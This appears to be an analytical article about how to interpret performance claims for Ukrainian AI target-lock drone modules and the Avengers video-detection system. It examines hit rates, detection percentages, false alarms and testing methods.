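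A hit rate could rise this much without the software recognizing vehicles. Suppose a pilot would hit 80% of targets with an undisturbed link, but jamming cuts the link before impact in 75% of flights, and every such drone misses. The hit rate is then 0.25 × 80%, or 20%. If target lock guides every drone through the last few hundred meters as well as the pilot would have, the rate rises to 80%, even though the pilot is no better at recognizing a tank.

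The Fourth Law's product seems to use some recognition. Older locks follow a patch of pixels, which changes when a vehicle enters shade or passes behind trees. Azhnyuk said the newer software recognizes the target as it passes through shadows or tree lines. This requires roughly identifying the object, so a cage or net could in principle weaken the lock. The effect would probably be small, because the software has already tracked that vehicle, with its cage or net, in earlier frames.

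Units have good reason to buy the module even if the true increase is much less than 60 points. At $500 per drone and a 20% hit rate, a hit costs $2,500. The module raises the drone's cost to $570, so it pays for itself if the hit rate rises to 23%. Widespread adoption is therefore evidence that the module raises the hit rate, but not that it quadruples it. The 80% could also reflect which pilots got the modules first, or which flights they used them on. An army could check by fitting modules to a random half of the drones in each shipment and having the same pilots fly both kinds on the same days.

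Some analysts find that the same products mostly offer target lock. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank or other vehicle from a human "but not more than that". Bondar attributed this partly to the training footage, most of which came from cheap analog cameras, and suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI. Azhnyuk himself said that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already possible but that mass deployment wasn't in sight.

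These positions differ more on what the hit rates prove than on the hit rates themselves. Sources also disagree about how well software recognizes decoys. CSIS reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Breaking Defense reported that Ukrainian decoys, such as fake HIMARS rocket launchers, routinely fooled Russian drone operators, and that machine vision was even easier to deceive. Neither report gives numbers. Software with a thermal camera might detect that a wooden launcher has no warm engine, while software that uses only shape and color will probably identify a good copy as real with high confidence.

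Hipp's company claims actual target recognition. Hipp told Euromaidan Press that its model, trained on "millions" of videos, could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. The demonstration showed pictures of Russian vehicles with a percentage above each, lower for vehicles in the background and reaching 90% for some closer ones. These are confidence scores, and a model could give 90% to every harvester it mistook for a tank. Scores should drop as detail disappears, so the lower scores for distant vehicles are reassuring, but they don't show how often the model was right.

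An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted, including tanks in fields. This is better evidence than a demonstration because the officer compared software and people on the same kind of footage, and had no product to sell. But the officer spoke anonymously, gave no count and didn't name the software.

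### What Avengers finds 70% of

Unlike the drones, Avengers runs on servers. It analyzes video from drones and fixed cameras inside Vezha, DELTA's video module, and marks possible targets for people to check, which puts it at the suggest level. Maksym Korzhenevsky, who led its creation from 2022, said in dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022* that some of the models made with it were "perhaps the best in the world". He also recalled that nobody could have promised the system's performance in advance, because everything about it was a hypothesis to test.

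The first well-known figure came on September 23, 2024, when the ministry announced that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024). These were almost certainly sightings rather than separate vehicles, because two weeks at that rate would exceed all the Russian equipment losses that the Oryx volunteers documented in more than four years. If ten drones film the same truck, the system may count it ten times. The figure also doesn't show how many of the detections were really vehicles.

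In 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported from the London Defence Conference, in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, that Avengers could identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds. Officials have since kept the 70% figure but worded the claim differently. The ministry's article for the government site Digital State, *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, says the system can "recognize and classify" 70%. In August 2026, the ministry wrote that Avengers detects 70% of all enemy targets, and in *Smart weapons* that it detects 70% of the equipment shown in Vezha's streams.

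Classifying targets is harder than detecting them, and "all enemy targets" could include infantry, who are much smaller than trucks. If the 70% figure covered only tanks in 2025 but both tanks and soldiers in 2026, the system would have improved a great deal. If the ministry has simply repeated an old measurement, the figure applies to an older version of the software, which the ministry has retrained many times since.

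The percentage also needs a total. Nobody knows how many vehicles were in front of the cameras, so the total is most likely the number that human analysts marked in a set of test videos. Avengers would then find 70% of what careful analysts find, which is consistent with the officer's complaint about missed tanks. That is still very useful, because no army has enough analysts to watch 100,000 streams a month carefully. But vehicles that both the analysts and the software missed are not in that total, so the share of all vehicles present must be lower than 70% unless the analysts missed nothing.

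It also matters whether the 70% refers to vehicles or to video frames. Software with only a 10% chance of finding a certain truck in any one frame would have a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 12 independent frames, though it would need more frames of real video. So a detector that fails in most frames could still find 70% of vehicles. That would be good enough for an analyst with a long recording, but useless for a drone with two seconds left to choose a target.

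The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, so the claim of 70% doesn't show how many of the software's alerts are right. Suppose the 100,000 monthly streams show two enemy vehicles each, and the software finds 70% of the vehicles, or 140,000. With one false alarm per stream, 58% of its alerts would be right. With ten per stream, only 12% would be right, and dismissing the false alarms at five seconds each would take people almost 1,400 hours a month.

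The statements also give no results for caged, covered or burned vehicles. In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the ministry said that new training data improves detection in hard cases such as tanks camouflaged in forests. The Digital State article claims that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, which would be true even if it had done so only once.

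A system could find 70% of vehicles on average and still do much worse on covered vehicles than on plain ones. If 80% of the vehicles in the test were plain and the system found 80% of those, it would reach 70% overall while finding only 30% of the covered ones. If crews then covered half of all vehicles, it would find 55%. The gap might be smaller in reality, since the training footage comes from a front where many vehicles have cages, but the average alone doesn't show its size.

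If the test counted wrecks as enemy equipment, they could instead have raised the percentage without helping anyone choose a target. A burned-out tank in an open field is easy to find repeatedly because it doesn't move and may stay in view for months. The test also presumably judged which side a vehicle belonged to by where the drone was flying, so where both armies' vehicles mix, it would have counted Ukrainian ones as enemy.

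The 2.2-second figure is also hard to interpret. The ministry has given it as the time the system takes, but the Digital State article describes it as "as little as" 2.2 seconds, which would make it the best case. A modern detector processes one frame in a fraction of a second, so the figure probably includes transmission or waiting for several frames to agree. A truck at 60 kilometers per hour moves 37 meters in 2.2 seconds, which hardly matters to an analyst passing on a location. An attack drone at 100 kilometers per hour would cover 61 meters, but nobody has said that the figure applies to software on drones.

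In June 2026, Tsvok told LB.ua that the center was still working out with the units how to determine whether AI was speeding up strikes and making them more accurate. This suggests that the ministry itself wants better measures.

### Questions for checking a claim

An outsider can't inspect the software, but a maker or ministry could answer the following without revealing how it works:

1. **Who chose the object, and when?** A full recording of the operator's screen would show whether the box appeared before or after the operator's click. An edited clip that begins with the box already on the target can't.
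2. **What happens if the link fails before anyone chooses a target?** A drone that returns or crashes is at the follow or suggest level. One that goes on to attack is at the select level, whatever its brochure calls it.
3. **What is the percentage a percentage of?** The answer should specify vehicles or frames, who marked the correct answers, and whether infantry and wrecks count.
4. **How many false alarms does the software raise per hour at the same threshold?** Running it on video from a region far from the front, with farm machinery, buses and delivery trucks but no military vehicles, would give a clean figure, because every military label there is wrong.
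5. **How does it do on plain, caged, netted and burned vehicles separately?** To estimate a detection rate near 70% to within 5 percentage points, the test would need about 320 different vehicles of each kind.
6. **Did the test vehicles appear in footage recorded after the training footage?** Otherwise the result doesn't show how the software copes with the next cage.
7. **What would the same pilots have achieved without it?** A hit rate means little without a comparison on the same days and in the same sector.
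8. **Who ran the test, and can they publish the result?**

The last of these problems is becoming easier to solve. The British government is considering using the Avengers data for "decision support and target identification functions", a defense source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, so it has a reason to want reliable error rates. The footage can't leave Ukraine's protected system, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. But a British laboratory with no product to sell could test several companies' models inside that system, on the same hidden set of caged and burned vehicles, and publish the error rates without releasing any footage.
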